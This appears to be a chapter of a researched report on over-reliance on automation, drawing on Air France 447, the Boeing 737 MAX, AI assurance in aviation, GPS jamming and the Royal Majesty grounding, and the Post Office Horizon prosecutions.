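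In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this backup is weaker than it looks. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, though much of her argument fits a cockpit. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave people the parts that they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which creates several problems:

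- People are bad at watching for rare events. Even a motivated person struggles to pay close attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.
- Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again.
- Operators remember best the knowledge they use often, and they need an up-to-date picture of the situation to make a good decision. Someone who takes over suddenly has to build that picture first.
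- The machine can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until it reaches its limits and the operator inherits the problem at its worst.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also pointed out that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has foreseen. Accident rates suggest that automation hasn't made flying more dangerous overall, but her argument implies that some of the remaining accidents will happen when automation disengages, as it did on Air France flight 447.

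### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was at 35,000 feet near storms over the Atlantic, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed in its final report (2012).

1. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three, but the same ice affected them all, a common-cause failure.
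2. The computers could no longer trust the airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.
3. The co-pilot who took control pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed.
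4. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The correct response was to lower the nose, but he mostly kept it up, and neither pilot mentioned a stall.
5. The airspeed readings became valid again within about a minute. By then, the aircraft was close to stalling or had already stalled.
6. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.
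7. At very low measured speeds, the system treated its angle readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if he had done the wrong thing.

The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. It would probably have flown on safely if the pilots had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly unchanged.

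The crew relied too little on a correct stall warning. They may also have relied too much on the flight director, a display that shows pilots where to point the nose, because it appeared intermittently and at times showed that the nose should go up. But it would be unfair to blame only the pilots. The co-pilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude, so they lacked this backup skill because they had never been taught it, not because it had faded.

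Airbus and its regulators had classed the loss of airspeed readings as a major failure, on the assumption that crews could cope. But in 13 similar earlier incidents that BEA investigators studied, crews had seldom followed the official procedure, although none had lost control. Before the accident, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reviewed reports of iced probes but had not ordered airlines to replace them. Air France received its first batch of better probes only days before the crash.

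### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At steep angles they tended to push the nose up, which changed how the controls felt. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the signals. MCAS then depended on a single vane that measured the angle of the oncoming air, even though the aircraft had two. If the vane's reading was still too high after the pilot corrected the tail, MCAS could activate again a few seconds later.

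Boeing classed an unwanted activation of the system in normal flight as a major failure. The rule against single points of failure applies only to catastrophic failures, so the system was allowed to rely on one sensor. The classification assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds, as they would to other faults of the tail motor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by triggering the tail movement alone, without the several other warnings that a faulty vane would also set off. A US House committee reported in 2020 that in an earlier session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

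Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this did not know that Boeing had extended the function to low speeds.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement vane that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators gave this sequence in their 2019 report:

1. The control column began to shake, warning of a stall that was not happening, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed.
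2. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain used the switch on his control column to bring it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again.
3. He corrected it more than 20 times while the first officer looked through the handbook for a procedure.
4. The captain then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

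The same aircraft had behaved the same way the day before. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the tail motor and landed safely, but did not report the problem fully. A crew with better luck or skill could save the aircraft, so Boeing's assumption about pilots had some basis, but it was far too optimistic for a failure that a single bad sensor could cause.

Within days, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, the vane on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed shortly after take-off. The crew switched off the tail motor, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, MCAS activated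 once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagreed about the second crash. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the report neglected the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. Both could be right. The crew might have survived by slowing down, but a safe design would not have required them to solve this problem a few hundred metres above the ground.

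Boeing and the FAA made the worst errors of reliance here. Boeing relied on one sensor and on pilots reacting quickly. The FAA relied on Boeing's description of a function that had since changed, and then on a bulletin. The Lion Air crew relied on a manual that left out something they needed to know. This differs from automation bias, because the crew tried to counteract the automation throughout.

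The MAX returned to service in the US after the FAA approved changes in November 2020. MCAS now compares both vanes, activates only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls on the control column. Pilots must also practise in a simulator. At Congress's instruction, the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. The FAA had also taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and it gave that authority back to Boeing in July 2026 after an eight-month review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

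### What pilots lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues examined whether pilots lose the skills they need in an emergency. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various parts of the automation removed. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew seemed to keep these skills less well.

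Manual flying skill depends somewhat on practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016, *Flying the Needles*) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Short-haul pilots, who land more often, did better than long-haul pilots. The two groups may differ in other ways that could affect the result, but it fits what Bainbridge expected.

Surprise makes the problem worse. In another simulator study, Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 pilots emergencies such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded well when the emergencies unfolded as they did in training, but far less consistently when they came unexpectedly. Pilots who pass the same stall exercise every year may mainly be learning how to do that exercise. Both studies were small, and neither followed pilots over time, so they give only a rough idea of how quickly skills fade. Researchers have since looked for similar losses among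 doctors who use AI.

Training rules now address some of this. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. It also adopted a rule requiring airlines to train crews in simulators for full stalls, recovery from extreme positions and loss of reliable airspeed. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply, while similar EASA provisions had applied to airlines since May 2016. The unreliable-airspeed exercise covers what happened to Air France 447. In most of the other exercises pilots practise handling the aircraft, although Casner's results suggest that they need at least as much practice at working out what has gone wrong.

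It is hard to tell whether the training has worked. IATA recorded no accidents from loss of control in flight in 2025. The only earlier year without one was 2020, when there was far less traffic. This is encouraging because loss of control is a leading cause of deaths in aviation, but such accidents are so rare that one good year could be luck.

### Machine learning in the cockpit

Conventional assurance depends on engineers being able to explain why a system behaves as it does. Machine learning makes this difficult, because engineers train a model on examples instead of specifying its behaviour. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes how engineers can then no longer trace aircraft requirements through to the working software. For example, they can require a camera system that recognises runways to work in rain, and test it on thousands of rainy images.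 But they can't point to the part of the neural network that meets this requirement, or show by reading its numerical weights that the system will also work in wet snow at dusk. They also struggle to list the ways the system could fail, which is where a conventional safety analysis starts.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) think, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, that the near-complete understanding needed for very high assurance is currently infeasible for machine learning. If they are right, regulators can rely only on testing, and Butler and Finelli's arithmetic applies to a neural network as much as to any other software. Nobody has demonstrated a one-in-a-billion failure rate for conventional software either, but its engineers can at least give reasons for expecting it to work in conditions they did not test.

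Bloomfield and Rushby would rather surround the model with simpler systems that check it. Suppose that the model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and that a conventional monitor misses one such mistake in a million. If the two fail independently, the rates multiply as they did for the valves, and a mistake gets through once in a billion hours. But here too the failures may not be independent. A camera used to check another camera may fail in the same fog, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that monitors for perception are hard to build without using machine learning too.

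The FAA separates "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It can assess learned AI before use and reassess each update. For learning AI, it would have to assess the learning process itself, which it still treats as a research problem. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but says its guidance on showing compliance is not. It wants to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects and work up from there. Engineers have already used machine learning indirectly, to develop the risk models behind ACAS X, the latest standard for systems that warn of mid-air collisions.

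Europe has gone further in writing rules. EASA (2026) ranks AI by its relationship with the user. Level 0 only processes information, Level 1 assists people, Level 2 acts under their supervision, and Level 3 may run with little or no human intervention. The agency proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025. These cover Levels 1 and 2 but not yet generative AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to fit the specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was working towards this.

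The technical standard awaited on both sides of the Atlantic has been delayed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the role expected of that person is realistic in an emergency. Boeing and Airbus would have benefited from asking the same question. The question may no longer arise at Level 3, because EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 allows for operations with the human far away or absent. Manufacturers could then no longer count on a pilot to take over when a system fails, so the machine and its backups would have to meet the one-in-a-billion limit on their own.

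## Satellite navigation: dependence without an adequate backup

Airliners must carry backups for systems whose failure would be catastrophic. The wider economy has no such rule for the Global Positioning System (GPS), the US military's navigation satellites, even though phones, ships, farms and power grids now use it. Anyone with a receiver can pick up the signals for free. The European Union, Russia and China run similar systems.

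### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts the time and its position. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so a signal that takes 0.07 seconds to arrive has travelled about 21,000 km. That distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Three such spheres meet at two points, one of which is normally far from the Earth's surface.

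In practice a receiver needs a fourth satellite, because its own clock is cheap and an error of a millionth of a second would shift every distance by 300 metres. If the clock is wrong by an amount b, then for each satellite:

speed of light × measured travel time = true distance + speed of light × b

The unknowns are the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error, b, so four satellites provide enough equations to find them all. The receiver therefore calculates the exact time along with its position.

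Many organisations use navigation satellites only for the time. Phone companies use it to stop neighbouring masts from transmitting over one another, grid operators to compare measurements from distant substations, and trading firms to time-stamp their deals. Most of their customers don't know that these services rely on satellites. In January 2016, a mistake during the retirement of one satellite caused others to broadcast a time that was 13 microseconds off. Navigation continued as normal, but telecoms equipment raised alarms for hours.

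The signal is also very weak by the time it arrives. A satellite transmits towards the Earth with an effective power of about 500 watts, from 20,000 km away. A one-watt jammer, a device that drowns out the signal, is 500 times less powerful, but at one kilometre from the receiver it is 20,000 times closer. Because received power falls with the square of distance, the jammer's signal arrives 20,000² / 500 = 800,000 times as strong. Receivers can pick out a GPS signal from somewhat stronger noise, but not from interference this strong.

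Spoofing means broadcasting a fake signal that receivers accept as real. It is possible because the civilian GPS signal has a public format and no digital signature.

Using several satellite systems helps if one breaks down. When Europe's Galileo system had an outage of about six days in July 2019, most phone users noticed nothing, because their phones also used GPS. Using several systems helps much less against jamming, because all their signals are weak and use the same or neighbouring frequencies. One jammer can therefore disrupt several systems at once, a common-cause failure.

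### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. A GPS receiver supplied the ship's position to the autopilot. The ship also had a receiver for Loran-C, an older system that used radio stations on land. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains how the ship ran aground.

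About 50 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. It ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west at about half a knot. The receiver stayed in this mode for more than 33 hours, longer than the 24 that Lee and See give.

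The ship had plenty of safeguards:

| Safeguard | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Alarm on the GPS receiver | It chirped for one second, in the chart room behind the main console. The installer had not connected a louder one. |
| The letters "DR" and "SOL" on the receiver's small screen | The officers copied coordinates from the same screen without noticing them. |
| A marker in the data saying that the position was invalid | The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the marker. They expected a failed receiver to send blanks. |
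| An autopilot alarm for positions that disagreed by more than 200 metres | It compared the receiver's estimate with the autopilot's own, and both came from the same compass and speed readings. |
| Hourly positions plotted by hand | The officers took them from the GPS receiver. |
| Depth alarm | Someone had left it set to zero, as crews did in harbour. |
| Loran-C receiver | It was working, but the officers did not systematically compare it with GPS. |

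On the second evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected one at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 15 miles away. The second officer, who took over from him, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. The second officer did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

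The NTSB called this a "silent" failure, one in which a system stops working properly but its output still looks normal. A blank screen would have been safer, because the officers would have had to find their position some other way.

Earlier GPS failures on this ship had also misled the crew. These usually lasted a few minutes, while something blocked the antenna. The map on the radar screen would jump about, and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. The officers therefore had good reason to think they would notice a failure, but they had seen only failures that were easy to notice. Anyone who judges a system by the errors they have caught has the same problem.

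To detect a silent failure, people need a second source that doesn't share the fault. Neither the autopilot alarm nor the hand-drawn positions provided one, although both seemed to, because each check compared the faulty estimate with something derived from the same readings.

### Jamming and spoofing in 2025 and 2026

Spoofing, or broadcasting fake GPS signals, can cause a silent failure, whereas jamming usually causes an obvious one. The US Army seems to prefer an obvious failure when civilians are nearby. For some tests at its White Sands range in New Mexico, it surrounds the range with powerful jammers to keep fake GPS signals from misleading aircraft, according to the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026).

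IATA found that airlines' reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193% higher. Interference may nevertheless have peaked in 2024. A year before IATA released those figures, its head said that jamming had risen 175% and spoofing 500% between 2023 and 2024 (Nigerian NewsDirect, 2025), so either the numbers fell in 2025 or IATA changed how it counted. A US database of crew reports contains about half a dozen interference cases a year up to 2023, 50 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA. None of these figures include spoofing that crews failed to notice.

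Airliners can usually navigate without satellite signals because they also carry inertial systems, which track the aircraft's movements, and can use radio beacons on the ground. Noëth (2026), in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, reported that suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands on 9 November 2026.

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, the pilots of an air ambulance in New Mexico told air traffic control that they had lost GPS. Controllers gave them headings to fly and asked the military to stop jamming, which it did within minutes. At 12:08 a.m. the pilots reported that they could see their destination and would land visually. Controllers then told the military that it could resume jamming. At 12:15 the aircraft hit a mountain in the dark, killing all four people on board.

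The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the crash. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) quotes John Cox, a retired airline pilot, who said that losing GPS should not mean losing an aircraft, so something else must have gone wrong. The pilots had other ways to navigate and an official notice about the jamming, but the notice gave the affected area as coded coordinates, and the crew had less than an hour to prepare for the flight. AOPA describes three other aircraft that lost GPS nearby that night. One of those crews struggled to identify the ground beacon that was its fallback and needed more help from the controller.

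Ships face interference on a larger scale. Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, estimates in *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* that jamming affected 11,600 ships in the third quarter of 2025 and 6,700 in the fourth. Qatar halted shipping for two days in October 2025 because of jamming. After the US attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, jamming grew much worse in the Gulf, where Windward counted more than 1,650 affected ships on 7 March.

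Ships broadcast their GPS positions to one another to avoid collisions, so an error in one ship's position also appears on other ships' charts. An experienced crew may be able to steer through the Strait of Hormuz by eye, but its electronic chart also shows other ships in the wrong places, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Ships that appear to be on land are easy to disbelieve, but some errors are more plausible. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported false tracks near the strait on 10 March that showed ships sailing towards it in straight lines.

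JMIC (2026), a naval information centre, advised crews to check their positions against radar, landmarks and water depth, to plot by hand where necessary, and to put more people on the bridge. The Royal Majesty's officers should have done much the same. Traffic through the strait had fallen from about 138 ships a day to three, but the drop is a poor measure of jamming's effect, because there had been 20 attacks and other security incidents in the region since the start of March.

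### What losing GPS would cost

The best-known estimate of what a GPS outage would cost the United States comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International for NIST, the government's standards agency. The researchers consulted nearly 200 experts, surveyed land surveyors and smartphone users, and combined the answers with economic models and national statistics. They estimated that a 30-day outage would cost about $1 billion a day, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*. That was less than 2% of US output, which was then nearly $60 billion a day.

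ExecutiveGov (2019) reported that the loss would be 50% higher in April and May, when farmers use GPS to plant crops. RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* acknowledges that the loss would also depend on whether other countries' satellites still worked and how quickly each industry could go back to older methods. The study covers ten private industries and leaves out aviation. GPS has never failed completely for a month, so the loss estimate is based on experts' expectations, and they may have missed hidden uses of the time signal.

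The same study estimates the benefits of GPS since the 1980s at $1.4 trillion, about 90% of which came after 2010, according to RTI International. That is roughly $0.4 billion a day over the later period, less than half the estimated daily cost of an outage. Part of the gap exists because the benefits were still growing. But one would also expect a gap if businesses had scrapped their old equipment and lost the skills to use it, because losing GPS would then leave them worse off than they were before they had it.

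### Why there is no national backup

The US government knew by 2001 that GPS was vulnerable. A presidential directive of May 1998 had ordered a study from the transport department, whose Volpe Center carried it out. The department released the study on 10 September 2001, after months of delay over security concerns. Agencies then had to consider whether their backups were adequate, according to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001). Volpe found that atmospheric effects, buildings, other radio equipment and deliberate attacks could disrupt GPS (Bulk Transporter, *Vulnerability of Transportation Infrastructure That Relies on GPS Is Assessed in Report*, 2001). The department's follow-up plan, which the rail union BLET published, included deciding whether the country still needed Loran-C.

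In 2010 the Coast Guard switched off Loran-C. The government expected this to save $190 million over five years, or $38 million a year. RTI argues that a day's loss of GPS would cost far more than a backup, but that comparison ignores how likely an outage is. Like checking an AI draft, keeping a backup is worthwhile only if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Trajectory's *A Vulnerable GPS* estimates the loss from a 30-day outage at about $35 billion. If Loran-C could have prevented a tenth of that loss, keeping it would have been worthwhile as long as such outages happened more than about once in 90 years.

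Nobody knows whether they do. The tenth is also a guess, and perhaps too high, because few phone companies or farmers had Loran receivers. The economy also depended less on GPS in 2010 than in 2019. On these figures, closing Loran-C was therefore not obviously foolish, but the saving was small compared with the possible loss.

Supporters of a replacement mostly favour eLoran, an improved version of the old Loran system. Its land stations transmit at high power and low frequency, so its signal is far stronger than GPS's and a jammer would need a very large antenna. It can supply precise time as well as position. Because it does not use satellites, a solar storm or an attack in space is less likely to disable both eLoran and GPS.

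Critics reply that eLoran is less accurate and gives no altitude, and that it would help only people who bought new receivers. For many users, better local clocks, time signals sent through optical fibre or inertial systems may be better value. The transport department tested technologies from 11 companies in 2020 and found none that could replace GPS for everyone. That result is a good reason to build several backups, but it has also made it easier not to build any.

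In 2018 Congress required by law a land-based backup for timing within two years, subject to funding, but none was in place by the deadline. Britain ended its eLoran navigation service in 2015 and in 2025 committed money to developing a new one. In November 2026 the GAO, which audits for Congress, reported in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* that the FAA still had work to do on both problems.

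GPS undermined its alternatives by being better and free. A shipowner benefits from GPS every day, but a Loran receiver is useful only in a rare outage, so each owner can reasonably stop buying one. As users leave, the stations cost more per remaining user, and closing them also begins to seem reasonable. But much of the loss in an outage would fall on people who had no say in these decisions, such as phone users who have never heard of GPS timing. Customers of a cheap and capable AI service could abandon their alternatives in the same way.

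A backup helps only if people use it. Near Bermuda, the Royal Majesty's GPS and Loran-C receivers normally agreed to within about a mile, so a drift of half a knot would have stood out within a few hours. If the captain had required his officers to plot every second position from Loran-C, they would probably have discovered the loose cable on the first afternoon.

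## The Post Office Horizon scandal: when courts presume a computer is right

The people who ran Britain's local post offices kept their only accounts on a computer system called Horizon. Unlike the crew of the Royal Majesty, whose second receiver would have exposed the fault in the first, they had nothing independent to check when Horizon showed money missing. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 of them between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

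### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run post offices under contract to the state-owned Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, in their branches. Horizon logged every sale, pension payment and cash delivery, and calculated how much cash the branch should hold:

expected cash = opening cash + money received − money paid out

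At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash in the branch. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference, called a shortfall.

A software fault in Horizon could change how much cash a branch was supposed to have while the cash in the till stayed the same. In 2015 a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, transferred £8,000 to a smaller branch nearby. The screen appeared to stick, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the £8,000 again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, worth £32,000 in total, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. Fujitsu then found 112 occurrences of the same fault over five years.

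A sub-postmaster who could not explain a shortfall could pay it, dispute it through a helpline, or sign accounts stating that the cash was there. Some signed because they could not otherwise open their branch the next day. Signing was false accounting, a crime even if no money had gone missing. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, as any organisation in England and Wales may do. It often dropped a theft charge if the defendant pleaded guilty to false accounting, and in those cases no court examined Horizon.

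The Post Office's main defence of Horizon was that it worked well in thousands of branches every day. This was mostly true, but it was a poor reason to believe that any particular shortfall was real. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and Horizon creates a serious false shortfall once in 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time but still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If sub-postmasters steal from another 14 branches in the same year, half of the serious shortfalls are false. Prosecutors needed to know that proportion, and they could not work it out from Horizon's overall reliability alone.

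### The presumption and the error logs

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how this came about. Section 69 of a 1984 act allowed courts to admit a computer record only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

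The presumption can be rebutted. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the record has to prove that the software was working. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, the defendant is unlikely to find such evidence without access to the system. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but a sub-postmaster could see only the reports that Horizon printed in the branch.

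Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, repeatedly called the helpline about shortfalls that reached roughly £25,000. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the judge decided that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects, and that Castleton was bound by his signed accounts unless he could show they were wrong. Having to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

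Seema Misra had lawyers and an expert witness when a jury tried her for stealing £74,000 in October 2010. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more information about Horizon's faults, and the court refused to stop the trial when they did not get it. Days before the trial, Post Office lawyers had received a report of a fault that had corrupted the accounts of about 60 branches, but they did not give it to the defence. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. One of the Post Office's lawyers wrote afterwards that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

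It is hard to say how much of this the presumption caused. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published on the news site Post Office Scandal, says its author knew of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone had quoted the presumption. It may still have mattered, because lawyers have less reason to challenge a computer record if they know the court will accept it. But keeping section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords ruled that a store detective with no computer expertise could vouch for a shop's tills. Fujitsu's staff also kept using section 69's wording in their witness statements long after it was repealed, assuring courts that the computer had been operating properly, so a court that required this assurance would have received it.

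### What the High Court found

In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 people led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates sued the Post Office as a group. Earlier judges had each heard about one branch, where theft or carelessness was a plausible explanation, but hundreds of similar accounts suggested a common cause. Together, the claimants could also pay for an expert to go through thousands of Fujitsu's error records.

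Mr Justice Fraser gave two main judgments in 2019. In March he decided that the Post Office owed sub-postmasters a duty of good faith, and that it could not treat them as automatically liable for every shortfall. The Post Office responded by asking him to step down for bias, without success. In December he ruled on Horizon itself:

- Faults in the software could create false shortfalls, and had done so many times.
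- The version that branches used until 2010 was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was somewhat better but still had faults that affected accounts.
- Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.
- Sub-postmasters did not have the information they needed to find out what had caused a shortfall.

He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, later concluded that senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*.

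The Post Office relied too heavily on Horizon partly because of automation bias and partly because its staff had an interest in the system being right. Admitting a fault would have cast doubt on past convictions and on money the Post Office had already collected.

### How courts correct their own mistakes

Courts also make mistakes, but the rate is hard to measure because there is no infallible verdict to compare theirs with. Counting exonerations underestimates it, since most convicted people get little attention after their trial. Gross and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, found a way around this problem for defendants sentenced to death in the United States. Lawyers and judges examine these cases exceptionally closely, but much of that effort ends once a prisoner is no longer at risk of execution.

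The study followed 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, of whom 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated by the end of 2004. Many others had left death row, often because a court had reduced their sentence to life in prison. The researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a trial. They calculated the rate of exoneration in each year among prisoners still under threat of execution, then combined these rates to estimate that 4.1% would have been exonerated after 21 years if everyone had remained under threat (95% confidence interval: 2.8% to 5.2%).

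Applying the 4.1% rate to all 7,482 people sentenced to death gives about 307 innocent people, 190 more than courts had identified. The researchers regard the rate as a conservative estimate, since even 21 years of scrutiny will miss some innocent people. The estimate assumes that people who left death row could have been exonerated about as often as those who stayed. It is also weak evidence about other crimes, because murder trials rarely depend on accounting software and most defendants in ordinary cases plead guilty.

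Courts have three main protections against such errors, and all of them failed the sub-postmasters for years.

Prosecutors must give the defence any material that might undermine their case. This duty works only if they look for it and hand it over. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so no independent body decided what to disclose. Andrew Green argues in *The justice system’s role in non disclosure of Horizon material* that courts share the blame, because they held closed hearings in which Post Office lawyers claimed that disclosing Horizon material would be against the public interest.

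In adversarial testing, each side challenges the other's evidence in front of a judge or jury. A guilty plea skips this step. In the cases that went to trial, the defence cross-examined witnesses about a system that only the other side could inspect.

An appeal court can overturn a conviction if new evidence makes it unsafe, but someone has to find that evidence first. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it had failed to mention Horizon faults he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but it did not give the advice to the people already convicted. Defence lawyers learned of it only in 2020.

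Using evidence from the *Bates* case, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, finding that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made fair trials impossible. Individual appeals were so slow that Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by law in May 2024. The law did not cover about 100 prosecutions that the government's benefits department brought with the Post Office's support. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that the review of those cases was still behind schedule.

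### Redress in 2026

The *Bates* claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the case. Later schemes have paid far more. Lloyd (2026) reported in *Post Office scandal* that by October 2026 the total had passed £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled. People the Post Office wrongly prosecuted have until summer 2027 to apply for compensation.

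Although a high proportion of claims have been settled, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the process as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's own approach more than its lawyers. In June, MPs urged ministers to clear the remaining claims in the largest scheme by the end of the year and asked Fujitsu for an immediate interim payment, according to *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (Morning Star, 2026). Money also can't repair the worst of the damage. The inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

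In the 1990s, before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. The first appeal against a conviction based on Capture had reached the Court of Appeal by March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing it. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office's opposition seemed to continue the argument that the computer could not be wrong.

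### Should courts keep the presumption?

Ministers in successive governments have defended the presumption by arguing that almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, so a change could delay trials and burden prosecutors. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records two of them making this argument in almost the same words.

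Breath tests show why the cost of proving that software worked matters. The police use approved devices, take two samples from each driver and rely on the lower reading. If every accused driver could make the prosecution prove that the software worked, guilty drivers would have good reason to demand it every time. If 40,000 drivers a year did so and each expert report cost £2,000, the reports would cost £80 million a year.

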